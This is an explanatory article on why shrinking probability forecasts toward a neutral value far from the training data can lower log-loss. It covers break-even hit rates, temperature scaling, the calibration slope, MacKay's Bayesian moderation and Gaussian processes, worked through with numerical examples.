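# Why predictions that shrink toward a neutral value far from the data can lower log-loss, and what the hedge costs

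## Log-loss, log-odds and predictions far from the training data

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely something is, such as rain tomorrow or a tumour in a scan. Statistical models and neural networks learn to make these forecasts from training data, a set of examples that each pair an input (such as a photograph or a row of measurements) with a label recording the outcome. Training adjusts the weights in a formula until its forecasts fit the labels well. The trained formula returns a probability for every possible input, including inputs unlike any in the training data.

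Machine-learning researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, and they are common in practice. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, give the example of a weather chatbot. It is trained on questions about the weather, but users can type anything, and it has to predict what they want each time. Liu and colleagues point out that even an unlimited supply of weather questions would not determine the right predictions for other inputs.

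*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, by the political scientists King and Zeng, illustrates the problem of extrapolation with a straight-line model in which one more year of education adds $1,000 to annual income. The same line predicts an extra $10,000 for ten more years and $50,000 for fifty. Analysts assume the line holds for every value of x, but they can check it only in or near their data. The usual confidence interval gives little protection against this error because, although it widens with distance from the data, it assumes that the shape of the curve is correct. King and Zeng draw a straight line and a quadratic curve that are indistinguishable within the range of the data, but farther out the quadratic leaves the line's confidence interval. They add that choosing a model more carefully is futile here, since there is no evidence far from the data by which to compare models.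 Better data, better theory or a different question would help.

Sometimes a learner must make a forecast even when the input is far from its training data. It can extend its fitted pattern at full strength, or it can shrink the forecast part or all of the way toward a neutral value, which is the forecast it would make if the input carried no information. That value might be one half or the base rate (the overall frequency of the outcome). Which policy does better depends on how often the pattern holds there and on how heavily the score penalizes confident mistakes.

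### Log-loss and log-odds

Log-loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast assigned to the actual outcome, measured in nats (base 2 would give bits). Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 for rain scores 0.223 if it rains and 1.609 if it stays dry, while a forecast of one half scores 0.693 either way. The loss has no upper limit. If the forecast event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.999 scores 6.9 and a forecast of exactly 1 scores infinity.

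Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the logarithmic score back to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. They write it as a reward to maximise, so its sign is the opposite of log-loss. The forecasting website Metaculus scores its users with versions of it, according to *Scoring Rules*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum. Minimising log-loss over a training set is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a statistical model. People therefore often judge a classifier by the same quantity that its training minimised.

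Log-loss is strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a loss as proper if its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast gives a higher expected loss. For example, if the true chance of rain is 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected log-loss of 0.500, compared with 0.526 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.545 for a forecast of 0.9.

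This may seem to rule out any gain from hedging, that is, from giving up some score if the model is right in order to lose less if it is wrong. If the truth is 0.8, retreating to 0.7 costs 0.026 nats and buys nothing. But the comparison starts from a known truth. Far from the data, the output of a fitted formula is only a candidate for the true probability, and it may be a bad one. Let the true probability be 0.6 and the formula's output 0.9. Moving the forecast to 0.7 then lowers the expected log-loss from 0.984 to 0.696. Propriety and a profitable hedge are compatible, then, as long as the hedge moves the forecast closer to the truth in the sense that log-loss measures. (How often the favoured outcome has to occur before boldness pays is a matter of algebra.)

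Many classifiers first compute a forecast as log-odds, then convert it to a probability. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.386, and a probability of one half means log-odds of zero. Log-odds can be any real number, so a formula can add up evidence on this scale without producing a probability below 0 or above 1.

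The sigmoid, or logistic, function turns log-odds z back into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is 0.953 at z = 3. *The early origins of the logit model* (2004) credits the function to the Belgian mathematician Verhulst, who probably invented it in 1838 to describe population growth and named it in 1845. With more than two possible labels, a network usually computes one score per label and applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, while three equal scores become one third each. With two labels, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid of the difference between the scores.

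When a forecast gives an outcome log-odds of z and the outcome does not occur, the log-loss is almost exactly z once z is above about 3. When the outcome does occur, the log-loss is already close to zero at that point, so raising z further can reduce it only slightly. Going from log-odds of 3 to log-odds of 9 lowers the log-loss by less than 0.05 nats if the forecast is right and raises it by about 6 nats if it is wrong.

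Calibration is different from a low log-loss. A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about eighty of a hundred days given a 0.8 probability of rain. Someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day can meet this standard without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. Gneiting and Raftery say such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, their word for how concentrated a forecast is. Liu and colleagues reject the usual calibration error as a training objective for the same reason, and turn to strictly proper scores such as log-loss. Calibration is also averaged over the test inputs, so a forecaster can be well calibrated on familiar inputs and still make very poor forecasts on unfamiliar ones.

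### A fitted slope of 1.5

A single numerical input x is enough to show the problem. Let the training inputs come from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let each carry a label of 0 or 1. Training has produced the formula

log-odds of label 1 = 1.5x

so that the forecast is the sigmoid of 1.5x. At x = 2, where there are still some data, the log-odds are 3 and the forecast is 0.953. At x = 6 there are none. The log-odds there are 9 and the forecast is 0.99988.

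| Input x | Share of training inputs above x | Log-odds | Forecast for label 1 | Log-loss if the label is 1 | Log-loss if the label is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 | 1.701 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 3.049 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 4.5 | 0.989 | 0.011 | 4.511 |
| 6 | one in a billion | 9 | 0.99988 | 0.0001 | 9.000 |

The forecasts become more confident down the table, even though there is less evidence to support them. Liu and colleagues describe the same behaviour in ordinary deep classifiers, whose confidence depends on an input's distance from the decision boundary (where the forecast switches from one label to another), not on its distance from the training data. Here the boundary is at x = 0, so an input at x = 6 is three times as far from it as an input at x = 2, and its log-odds are three times as large.

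The training data barely constrain the forecast at x = 6. Waghmare and Ziegel extend propriety to forecasts that depend on an input. They show that a family of forecasts, one for each x, has the lowest expected score exactly when it matches the true probabilities at almost all the inputs that the distribution produces. In regions with zero probability, the forecast doesn't affect the expected score. A normal distribution gives some probability to values above 6, so an infinite sample and a flexible enough formula would determine the forecast there too, but no real sample is nearly large enough. If every label above x = 6 were 0, even though the formula assigns high probability to 1 there, its average log-loss over the training distribution would rise by only about nine billionths of a nat.

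Suppose a rival curve has log-odds that follow 1.5x up to x = 3 and then fall at the same rate, reaching zero at x = 6. A thousand training examples would include one or two inputs above 3, far too few to choose between the curves. At x = 6 the original curve gives a probability of 0.99988 and the rival gives one half. King and Zeng prove a general limit on how much two curves can differ. If they agree at some point, and their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂ in size, then at distance d from that point they differ by at most (L₁ + L₂)d. Here both slopes are 1.5 in size and the last point of agreement is 3 away, so the maximum gap is 9 in log-odds, which is exactly how much the two curves differ at x = 6. Because the limit is only an upper bound, two well-fitting models may disagree more at greater distances from the data, or they may continue to agree.

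D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found this disagreement in large neural networks. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they compared networks from the same training procedure that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights. The networks did about equally well on fresh data from the training domain, but their performance diverged on stress tests, such as evaluations on data that differed from the training set in a specific way. The team found evidence of this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. The divergence points to underspecification because, if the networks had simply learned the wrong pattern from the data, they should all have failed in the same way. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) later built this idea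 into a definition and measured underspecification by the number of ways to fit the data that yield different out-of-distribution predictions.

The bold forecast at x = 6 may still be right. The question usually arises under covariate shift, which *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. In the example, training inputs might cluster around 0 and test inputs around 6. The true chance of label 1 at x = 6 has not changed, but nobody had observed it during training. D'Amour and colleagues report a case that is not covariate shift. A classifier for skin lesions relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had put around lesions they judged cancerous. If the classifier is used before any doctor has marked the skin, those lesions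 also appear without ink, so the probability of cancer given a photograph without ink differs from what it was in training.

A correct formula remains optimal under covariate shift. If some setting of the weights reproduces the true probabilities at every x, it minimises expected log-loss at each x, and therefore under any distribution of inputs (Tian, 2024, *Lecture 3*). If the true log-odds are 1.5x at every x, then 0.99988 is the best forecast at x = 6, and shrinking it raises expected log-loss. The reason to shrink is the chance that the true log-odds differ from 1.5x far from the data.

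### Shrinking the weights, shrinking the far output, refusing to answer

"Caution" and "shrinkage" can refer to several different policies. The puzzle about log-loss concerns a learner that leaves its forecasts alone near the training data and moves them toward a neutral value far away. At x = 2, the learner keeps its log-odds of 3 and its forecast of 0.953. At x = 6, it might halve the log-odds from 9 to 4.5, for a forecast of 0.989, or set them to zero, for a forecast of 0.5. If the label turns out to be 0, halving the log-odds reduces the loss from 9 nats to 4.5, and setting them to zero reduces it to 0.693. The learner needs a way to tell whether an input is far from the training data, which the log-odds formula 1.5x does not provide.

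Shrinking the weights lowers confidence on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. Statisticians do this with ridge regression and machine-learning engineers with weight decay, both of which penalize large weights during training. Suppose the penalty halves the slope from 1.5 to 0.75. The forecast at x = 6 becomes 0.989, the same as under the milder hedge above, but the forecast at x = 2 also drops, from 0.953 to 0.818. If the original forecast was right at x = 2, the expected log-loss there rises from 0.191 to 0.273, even though the data could have supported the sharper forecast. The smaller slope does not bring the forecast back toward one half as x grows. The forecast still becomes overconfident, but reaches 0.99988 at x = 12 instead of x = 6. A penalty on the weights can be worth having for other reasons, chiefly because a small sample tends to exaggerate slopes.

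A learner can also abstain. Log-loss can only score a probability, so anyone who allows abstention has to choose a score for it. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues set the reward at +1 for the correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and trained their networks to predict the reward of each option. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, answering has an expected reward of 5p − 4, so it is better than abstaining only when p exceeds 0.8. The forecast of 0.953 at x = 2 is well above that threshold. At x = 6, a learner whose prediction has shrunk to one half should abstain, but one that has only halved its log-odds still predicts 0.989 and should answer, as it would have without the hedge.

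## When a less extreme forecast has the lower log-loss

Let p be the true probability of an outcome and q the forecast for it. The expected log-loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q) = H(p) + D(p, q)

H(p) is the entropy of the outcome, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is the expected loss of a forecaster who knows p. D(p, q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the forecast, p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Every proper score splits into an entropy and a divergence like this. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) notes that empirical papers seldom use the split. Real data contain labels, not true probabilities, so we can't compute the two parts directly.

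A hedge can change only the divergence part of the expected log-loss. If an outcome's true probability p is below 1 and its forecast probability q approaches 1, the divergence grows without limit. A forecast that gives each of K classes a probability of 1/K always has a log-loss of ln K, which is 0.693 nats for two classes, 2.303 for ten and 6.908 for a thousand. This loss depends only on K, so it can be calculated in advance even where there is no data.

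At x = 6, the formula with log-odds of 1.5x gives log-odds of 9, or a probability of about 0.9999 that the label is 1. If the label is 1 in only 80% of cases at such inputs, this forecast points to the more likely label but is far too extreme. Its expected log-loss is 1.80 nats, nearly all of it from the 20% of cases where the label is 0. A forecast of 0.5 has an expected log-loss of 0.69 nats, and a forecast of 0.80 has 0.50, which is the entropy of the label. Subtracting that entropy from each loss gives divergences of 1.30, 0.19 and zero.

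Even the forecast of 0.80 may not give the lowest achievable log-loss. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) separates miscalibration from the loss caused by giving the same forecast to inputs with different true probabilities. Suppose the 80% is an average over two equally common kinds of far input, one where the label is always 1 and another where it is 1 in 60% of cases. The 1.80 nats then consist of 1.30 from miscalibration, 0.16 from giving both kinds the same forecast, and 0.34 that would remain even if each input's true probability were known. Shrinking can remove the 1.30, but removing the 0.16 requires a better model that can distinguish the two kinds.

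### Break-even hit rates

How often does the favoured outcome have to occur before a bold forecast beats one half? Let the forecast give that outcome log-odds of a, with a above zero, and let h be the hit rate. A miss costs ln(1 + e^a), and a hit costs exactly a less, so the average loss is ln(1 + e^a) − ha. Setting this equal to ln 2 gives the break-even hit rate

h = (ln(1 + e^a) − ln 2) / a

A forecast of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.595 and a log-loss of 4.605 nats when it is wrong. To match the average log-loss of a 0.5 forecast, which is 0.693 nats, it must be right (4.605 − 0.693)/4.595, or 85.1%, of the time. A forecast with log-odds of 9 must be right 92.3% of the time.

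For large a the formula is close to 1 − 0.693/a, so the highest miss rate at which a forecast still beats one half falls slowly as its log-odds rise. Log-odds of 9 correspond to about one miss in 8,100, but the forecast still beats one half if it misses less often than about one time in 13. A learner can therefore underestimate its miss rate by a factor of 600 and still do better than a learner that predicts one half. At a hit rate of 95%, for example, log-odds of 9 give an average log-loss of 0.45 nats, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of one half and 0.20 for a forecast of 0.95. Overconfidence alone is therefore a reason to shrink forecasts somewhat, but not necessarily all the way to one half.

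### The same forecasts under the Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Like log-loss, it is strictly proper, but it never exceeds 1. A forecast of one half always scores 0.25. A forecast of q with hit rate h has an expected score of q² − h(2q − 1), which equals 0.25 when h is (q + ½)/2, the midpoint between one half and the forecast. The break-even hit rate is therefore 74.5% for a forecast of 0.99, and it never exceeds 75%.

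| Forecast for the favoured outcome | Log-odds | Break-even hit rate, log-loss | Break-even hit rate, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 66.1% | 65.0% |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 73.2% | 70.0% |
| 0.953 | 3 | 78.5% | 72.6% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 85.1% | 74.5% |
| 0.99988 | 9 | 92.3% | 75.0% |

The Brier score and log-loss barely differ for modest forecasts but diverge for extreme ones. At x = 6 with 80% hits, they rank the policies differently. Full extrapolation has a better average Brier score than a forecast of one half, 0.20 against 0.25, but its log-loss is 1.1 nats higher. A forecast of 0.80, with a Brier score of 0.16, is best under both because both scores are proper.

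Log-loss also penalizes small errors more heavily when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) derives the approximate penalty for a forecast that misses the true probability p by a small amount e. Under the Brier score, the penalty is e² for every p. Under log-loss, it is e²/(2p(1 − p)), which is 2e² at p = 0.5 and about 50e² at p = 0.99.

Log-loss also penalizes an error away from one half more than an equal error toward it. If the truth is 0.8, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier score, but 0.9 has the higher expected log-loss. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that, for two outcomes, if two forecasts are equally far from the truth on opposite sides, the one with the higher entropy has the better expected log score. A forecaster who expects to be off by some amount, but doesn't know in which direction, therefore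 has a reason to lean toward one half under log-loss but not under the Brier score.

The appropriate score depends on how the forecast will be used. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), which compares scores for an event with a true probability of 0.001, suggests that the Brier score may suit tasks where overconfidence is less dangerous. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score where the difference between a very low and an extremely low probability matters. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) argues against using the log score to teach forecasting, partly because trainees who lose an enormous number of points on a few confident mistakes may overreact. The case for hedging far from the data therefore depends partly on the choice of score, and someone paid by the Brier score should hedge less.

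### Log-loss as the growth of a gambler's capital

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire and can bet on them at even money. Betting everything each time maximises the gambler's expected capital, but a single wrong tip loses all of it. Kelly instead maximised the long-run growth rate, which the gambler achieves by dividing the whole capital between the two outcomes in proportion to their probabilities.

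A gambler who splits all their capital between the two outcomes at even odds, in proportion to a forecast of q, multiplies it by 2q after a hit and by 2(1 − q) after a miss. The average growth per bet, in natural logarithms, is ln 2 minus the forecast's expected log-loss. A forecast of one half leaves the capital unchanged, while a bold forecaster's capital shrinks in the long run if the hit rate is below break-even. With 80% hits, a gambler who bets on a forecast with log-odds of 9 has a growth rate of −1.11 and loses about two thirds of the capital per bet in the long run. With a forecast of 0.80, the capital grows by about 21% per bet.

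Bookmakers seldom offer even money on everything. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which language models bet on English football, gives the general formula: growth equals the divergence from the truth to the market's probabilities minus the divergence from the truth to the bettor's. The bettor's capital therefore grows only if the bettor's probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's. The paper also describes how Bill Benter hedged when betting on Hong Kong horse races, staking only a fraction of the amount that Kelly's rule prescribes to reduce the damage from errors in his estimates. At even money, halving the stake is equivalent to moving the forecast halfway to 0.5 on the probability scale. The gambler with log-odds of 9 would then bet as if the forecast were 0.75, and if 80% of the bets won, the capital would grow by about 20% per bet instead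 of collapsing.

### Multiplying the log-odds by c

Partial shrinking is easier to analyse on the log-odds scale, where it means multiplying every value a by the same factor c. Setting c to 1 leaves the forecasts unchanged, and setting it to 0 turns every forecast into one half. A positive c can change the stated confidence but not which outcomes are favoured, so the hit rates stay the same.

For an input with log-odds a and a label y of 1 or 0, the log-loss after scaling is

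ln(1 + e^(ca)) − cay

Its derivative with respect to c is a(σ(ca) − y), where σ is the sigmoid function. The second derivative is a²σ(ca)(1 − σ(ca)), which is never negative. The loss is therefore convex in c, which means that its slope never decreases as c grows. Averaging over inputs preserves convexity. Writing E for the average over test inputs and their labels, the slope of the expected loss is

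at c = 1: E[a(σ(a) − y)]

at c = 0: E[a(½ − y)]

Each input's contribution to the slope at c = 1 is the forecast minus the label, multiplied by the log-odds a. If a is negative, the favoured label is 0, and measuring both factors from that label's side reverses both signs and leaves the product unchanged. The slope therefore compares the stated probability of the favoured outcome with how often that outcome occurs, giving more weight to more extreme forecasts. If the slope is positive, the forecasts are too confident on this weighted average, and a small reduction in c lowers the expected loss. If it is zero or negative, reducing c cannot lower the expected loss, because the loss is convex in c. A negative slope also means that the forecasts are too timid on this average and that c should be above 1.

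At c = 0 every forecast is one half. The slope of the log-loss there is negative if the favoured outcome occurs more than half the time, again weighting each forecast by the size of its log-odds. Some positive c then gives a lower log-loss than forecasting one half every time. If the slope is negative at 0 and positive at 1, the best c lies strictly between them.

In the example with 80% hits, the slope of the log-loss is 9 × (0.99988 − 0.8), or 1.80, at c = 1 and 9 × (0.5 − 0.8), or −2.70, at c = 0. The best c is 1.386 / 9, or 0.154, because it reduces the log-odds from 9 to 1.386, the log-odds of 0.8.

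| Factor c | Log-odds | Forecast | Expected log-loss with 80% hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.99988 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.989 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.905 | 0.55 |
| 0.154 | 1.386 | 0.800 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

Halving the log-odds (c = 0.5) removes half of the loss, but the result is still worse than a forecast of one half. Only values of c between zero and about 0.36 do better than that forecast. The slope of the loss at c = 0 guarantees that such values exist, but it doesn't determine how small they must be.

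The weights matter as well. Suppose nine tenths of the inputs have log-odds of 1 and a hit rate of 60%, while the rest have log-odds of 9 and a hit rate of only 20%. Although the favoured outcome occurs in 56% of all cases, the slope at c = 0 is 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.6) + 0.1 × 9 × (0.5 − 0.2), or +0.18. Every positive c therefore gives a higher log-loss than forecasting one half everywhere, because the few extreme forecasts mostly favour the wrong outcome.

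*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves the convexity for any number of classes and shows that the slope at c = 1 also equals the classifier's actual log-loss minus the log-loss it would have if its own probabilities were true. In the example, the forecast of 0.99988 would have an average log-loss of 0.001 nats if it were true, but its actual log-loss is 1.80. *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* (Ding, Han and colleagues, 2020) uses the same comparison to define forecasts as overconfident when their entropy is lower than their actual loss.

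At the best positive c the slope is zero, so the forecasts have exactly the log-loss we would expect if they were true. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) shows that they also have the highest entropy of any forecasts for which the average score of the true class equals the average score weighted by the forecast probabilities. They are therefore as uncertain as possible while still using the amount of signal that the labels reveal.

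### Temperature and the calibration slope

Machine-learning engineers usually divide the log-odds by a temperature, T = 1/c, rather than multiplying them by c. A temperature above 1 makes forecasts less extreme, and the best c of 0.154 corresponds to a temperature of about 6.5. *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps* (Qian, Liang and Adams, 2025) multiplies the scores by T, so its T is the c used here.

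With more than two classes, c multiplies all the scores before the softmax, and the forecast approaches equal probabilities as c approaches zero. Qian and colleagues show that a c below 1 moves probability from the more likely classes to the less likely ones, which raises entropy, but the gap between two classes' probabilities can still widen. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Halving the scores gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the gap between the second and third classes grows from 0.101 to 0.155.

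People choose c by minimising log-loss on a calibration set, labelled examples kept out of training. The loss is convex in c, so the best value is easy to find. The search fails if the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set, because the loss then keeps falling as c grows. Mattei and Loureiro warn that a calibration set that is too small can cause this and artificially increase overconfidence. One of their remedies is to cap c at 1.

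The idea long predates neural networks. Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician D. R. Cox, who in 1958 used the factor to test the calibration of forecasts for two outcomes. Forecasts passed his test if the best value was 1, and a value between 0 and 1 meant that the "probabilities vary too much". Medical statisticians still report this number as the calibration slope. A slope below 1 indicates predicted risks too close to 0 and 1, according to *Adaptive sample size determination for the development of clinical prediction models*, and the slope can itself serve as a shrinkage factor for future predictions. In their usual correction, *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression* multiplies the effects of all the predictors by one factor and then adjusts the intercept (the constant term) so that the average predicted risk is right.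 This moves each patient's forecast toward the average risk, which may be 3%, rather than toward one half as the correction above does.

### Near and far inputs need different factors

All of this assumes the same c for every input. Suppose half of the test inputs are at x = 2, where the formula's forecast of 0.953 is exactly right, and half are at x = 6, where the hit rate is 80%. The best c is 1 for the near inputs and 0.154 for the far ones. If both must share one c, the value that minimizes average log-loss is 0.237.

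| Choice of c | Forecast at x = 2 | Forecast at x = 6 | Loss at x = 2 | Loss at x = 6 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for all inputs | 0.953 | 0.99988 | 0.19 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.237 for all inputs | 0.671 | 0.894 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 1 near, 0.154 far | 0.953 | 0.800 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The compromise halves the average loss but more than doubles the loss at x = 2, where the forecast needed no correction. The forecasts are now too moderate near the data and still too extreme far from it, as at x = 6. These opposite errors cancel in the average that determines c.

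Finding even this compromise requires labels from x = 6. A calibration set drawn from the same source as the training data contains inputs like x = 2 and almost none like x = 6. The best c on that set is 1, so fitting c there leaves the loss of 1.80 unchanged. A good result on the calibration set therefore gives little assurance about far inputs.

Ding and colleagues met the averaging problem inside single images. Their networks label every pixel, and the labels are usually accurate in the interior of an object and more doubtful near its edge. In an example they present, one temperature made the forecasts well calibrated over the whole image but not within small patches of it. A second network that predicted a temperature for each pixel corrected the patches as well. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) makes the same objection for ordinary image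 classification, where a small but not negligible number of inputs account for the overconfidence, and fits a temperature to each input. (The measured gains from temperature scaling and its variants are a separate matter.)

A temperature that varies between inputs must still depend on something that distinguishes the forecasts that need shrinking from those that don't. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) bases it on where an input's forecast ranks by confidence. That would work for the formula 1.5x, because its confidence rises with distance from the training data. But a classifier with many input variables can give log-odds of 9 both to a photograph similar to its training data and to an image unlike any in its training set. A rule that uses only confidence must then apply the same c to both, although the best c may be 1 for the first forecast and near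 zero for the second.

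## Averaging over the models that the data leave open

Forecasts with the same log-odds may need different amounts of shrinking, and disagreement among models that fit the data about equally well can help identify which need more. These models give similar forecasts near the data, where the labels have ruled out most alternatives, but their forecasts usually diverge farther away.

Bayesian statistics combines the disagreeing models into one forecast. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all settings of the weights, and multiplies it by the probability that each setting gives to the training labels. The product, rescaled to add up to one, is the posterior, which measures how plausible each setting is given the training data. The Bayesian forecast is the average of all the settings' forecasts, weighted by the posterior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights keeps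 only the setting with the highest posterior, called the MAP (maximum a posteriori) solution.

Suppose slopes of 1 and 2 are equally plausible in the running example. At x = 2 they give forecasts of 0.881 and 0.982, which average 0.931, while the middle slope of 1.5 gives 0.953. At x = 6 they give log-odds of 6 and 12, and the middle slope gives 9. The two probabilities average 0.9988, which corresponds to log-odds of only 6.7. The sigmoid flattens as log-odds rise above zero, so the lower slope takes away more probability than the higher slope adds.

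Under log-loss, the best way to combine the candidate models is to average their probabilities, not their log-odds. The expected log-loss of a forecast is linear in the true probability p, so averaging this loss over the posterior only replaces p with its posterior mean. Because log-loss is proper, the best forecast is that mean. This assumes that the posterior weights the candidate models correctly.

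### MacKay's approximation

If the posterior gives the log-odds at some input a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the averaged forecast is an integral with no closed form. MacKay (1992), in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, proposed a simple approximation, which he described as a "moderation" of the most probable classifier's outputs, and reported that it improved performance. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, derive the approximation using Φ(t), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

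The derivation starts by replacing the sigmoid with a stretched version of Φ:

σ(a) ≈ Φ(λa), with λ = √(π/8) ≈ 0.627

This λ gives the two curves the same slope at zero, and they never differ by more than about 0.02. Now Φ(λa) is the probability that a standard normal variable ε falls below λa. If a is itself normal, ε − λa is normal with mean −λm and variance 1 + λ²s², so the average has an exact form:

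average of Φ(λa) = Φ(λm / √(1 + λ²s²))

Swapping Φ back for the sigmoid gives MacKay's formula:

averaged forecast ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8))

Averaging divides the log-odds by a temperature of √(1 + πs²/8). This temperature depends on how much the plausible models disagree about the input, so it can differ between two inputs with the same log-odds. The division never changes which of two outcomes the forecast favours, so the classifier keeps its original accuracy, as Kristiadi and colleagues point out.

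### A slope known to within 0.5

In the running example, suppose the posterior for the slope is normal with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5, roughly what forty training examples would give. The log-odds at x then have mean 1.5x and standard deviation 0.5x.

| Input x | Mean log-odds | Standard deviation | Temperature | Forecast at the mean slope | Averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
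| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 | 0.953 | 0.927 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.37 | 0.989 | 0.964 |
| 6 | 9 | 3 | 2.13 | 0.99988 | 0.986 |
| 12 | 18 | 6 | 3.89 | 0.99999998 | 0.990 |
| 60 | 90 | 30 | 18.8 | 1.000 | 0.992 |

Averaging lowers the forecast at x = 6 from 0.99988 to 0.986, which reduces the loss if the label is 0 from 9 nats to 4.2. With a hit rate of 80%, the expected log-loss drops from 1.80 to 0.86, still worse than the 0.69 from a forecast of one half.

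Going farther out does not bring the forecast back toward one half, because nearly every plausible slope is positive. For large x, the 1 under the square root hardly matters, and the mean and standard deviation both grow in proportion to x. Their ratio stays at 3, so the approximate forecast approaches σ(3/0.627), or about 0.992. The exact average approaches 0.9987, the posterior probability that the slope is positive, because a positive slope gives a forecast close to 1 there and a negative slope gives one close to 0.

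The gap between 0.992 and 0.9987 is an error in MacKay's formula. Φ and the sigmoid are close in absolute terms but differ greatly in their tails, and log-loss is sensitive to the tails. Numerical integration at x = 6 gives an averaged forecast of 0.994, not 0.986, so the approximation hedges more than the exact average. This happens to help when the hit rate is 80%, because the exact average would have an expected loss of 1.04 nats. If the posterior described the unknowns accurately, label 0 would occur at x = 6 only about once in 180 cases, and exact averaging would reduce the expected loss by only 0.016 nats per forecast.

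More training data would make the hedge even smaller. A thousand examples from the same source would reduce the standard deviation of the slope to about 0.1 and raise the averaged forecast at x = 6 to 0.9998, even though almost certainly none of those examples would lie near 6. The posterior would narrow because the formula uses one slope for every x, so labels near zero count as evidence about x = 6. King and Zeng's objection to confidence intervals applies here too, because the posterior's spread reflects uncertainty about the slope but not about whether the relationship is a straight line.

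Averaging has a larger effect when the candidates include curves of other shapes, such as the earlier rival curve, whose log-odds return to zero at x = 6. If the two curves fit the data about equally well, their relative weights stay close to their prior values. The averaged forecast at x = 6 is 0.95 if the rival has a weight of one tenth, and 0.75 if the curves have equal weights. The size of the hedge then depends mainly on how plausible the analyst found the rival before seeing any data.

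An input can also be unusual in a direction that never varied during training. For example, suppose a second measurement was always 0 in the training data, and its weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The training labels give no information about this weight, so its posterior is the same as its prior. At x = 2, raising the second measurement from 0 to 10 leaves the mean log-odds at 3 but increases the variance from 1 to 101, so the averaged forecast falls from 0.927 to 0.615. As the second measurement grows further and x stays at 2, the forecast does approach one half, because the spread grows while the mean stays fixed.

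### Gaussian processes with a local kernel

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, with no fixed formula and no finite list of weights. The values of the curve at any set of inputs are jointly normal, and a function called the kernel gives their covariances. A local kernel makes nearby values strongly correlated and distant values almost independent. The usual choice is

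k(x, x′) = τ² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

where τ is the prior standard deviation of the curve and ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly the correlation fades.

When the prior mean is zero, the posterior mean at a new input is a weighted sum of the kernel values between that input and the training inputs. The posterior variance is the prior variance τ² minus a term computed from the same kernel values. Far from the data, these kernel values approach zero, so the mean returns to zero and the variance to τ². With binary labels, the exact posterior is not normal, but the same limit holds because the curve's value there becomes independent of the labels. In that limit, the averaged forecast is one half.

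A simplified case shows roughly how fast the forecasts return to 0.5. Let the curve describe log-odds, with τ = 3 and ℓ = 1, and suppose that the data fix its value at 4.5 at x = 3 and have no other effect. MacKay's formula then gives forecasts of 0.989 at x = 3, 0.820 at x = 4, 0.572 at x = 5 and 0.506 at x = 6. The fitted pattern has almost no effect on this process's forecasts about three length scales from the data, whereas a fitted straight line keeps its slope.

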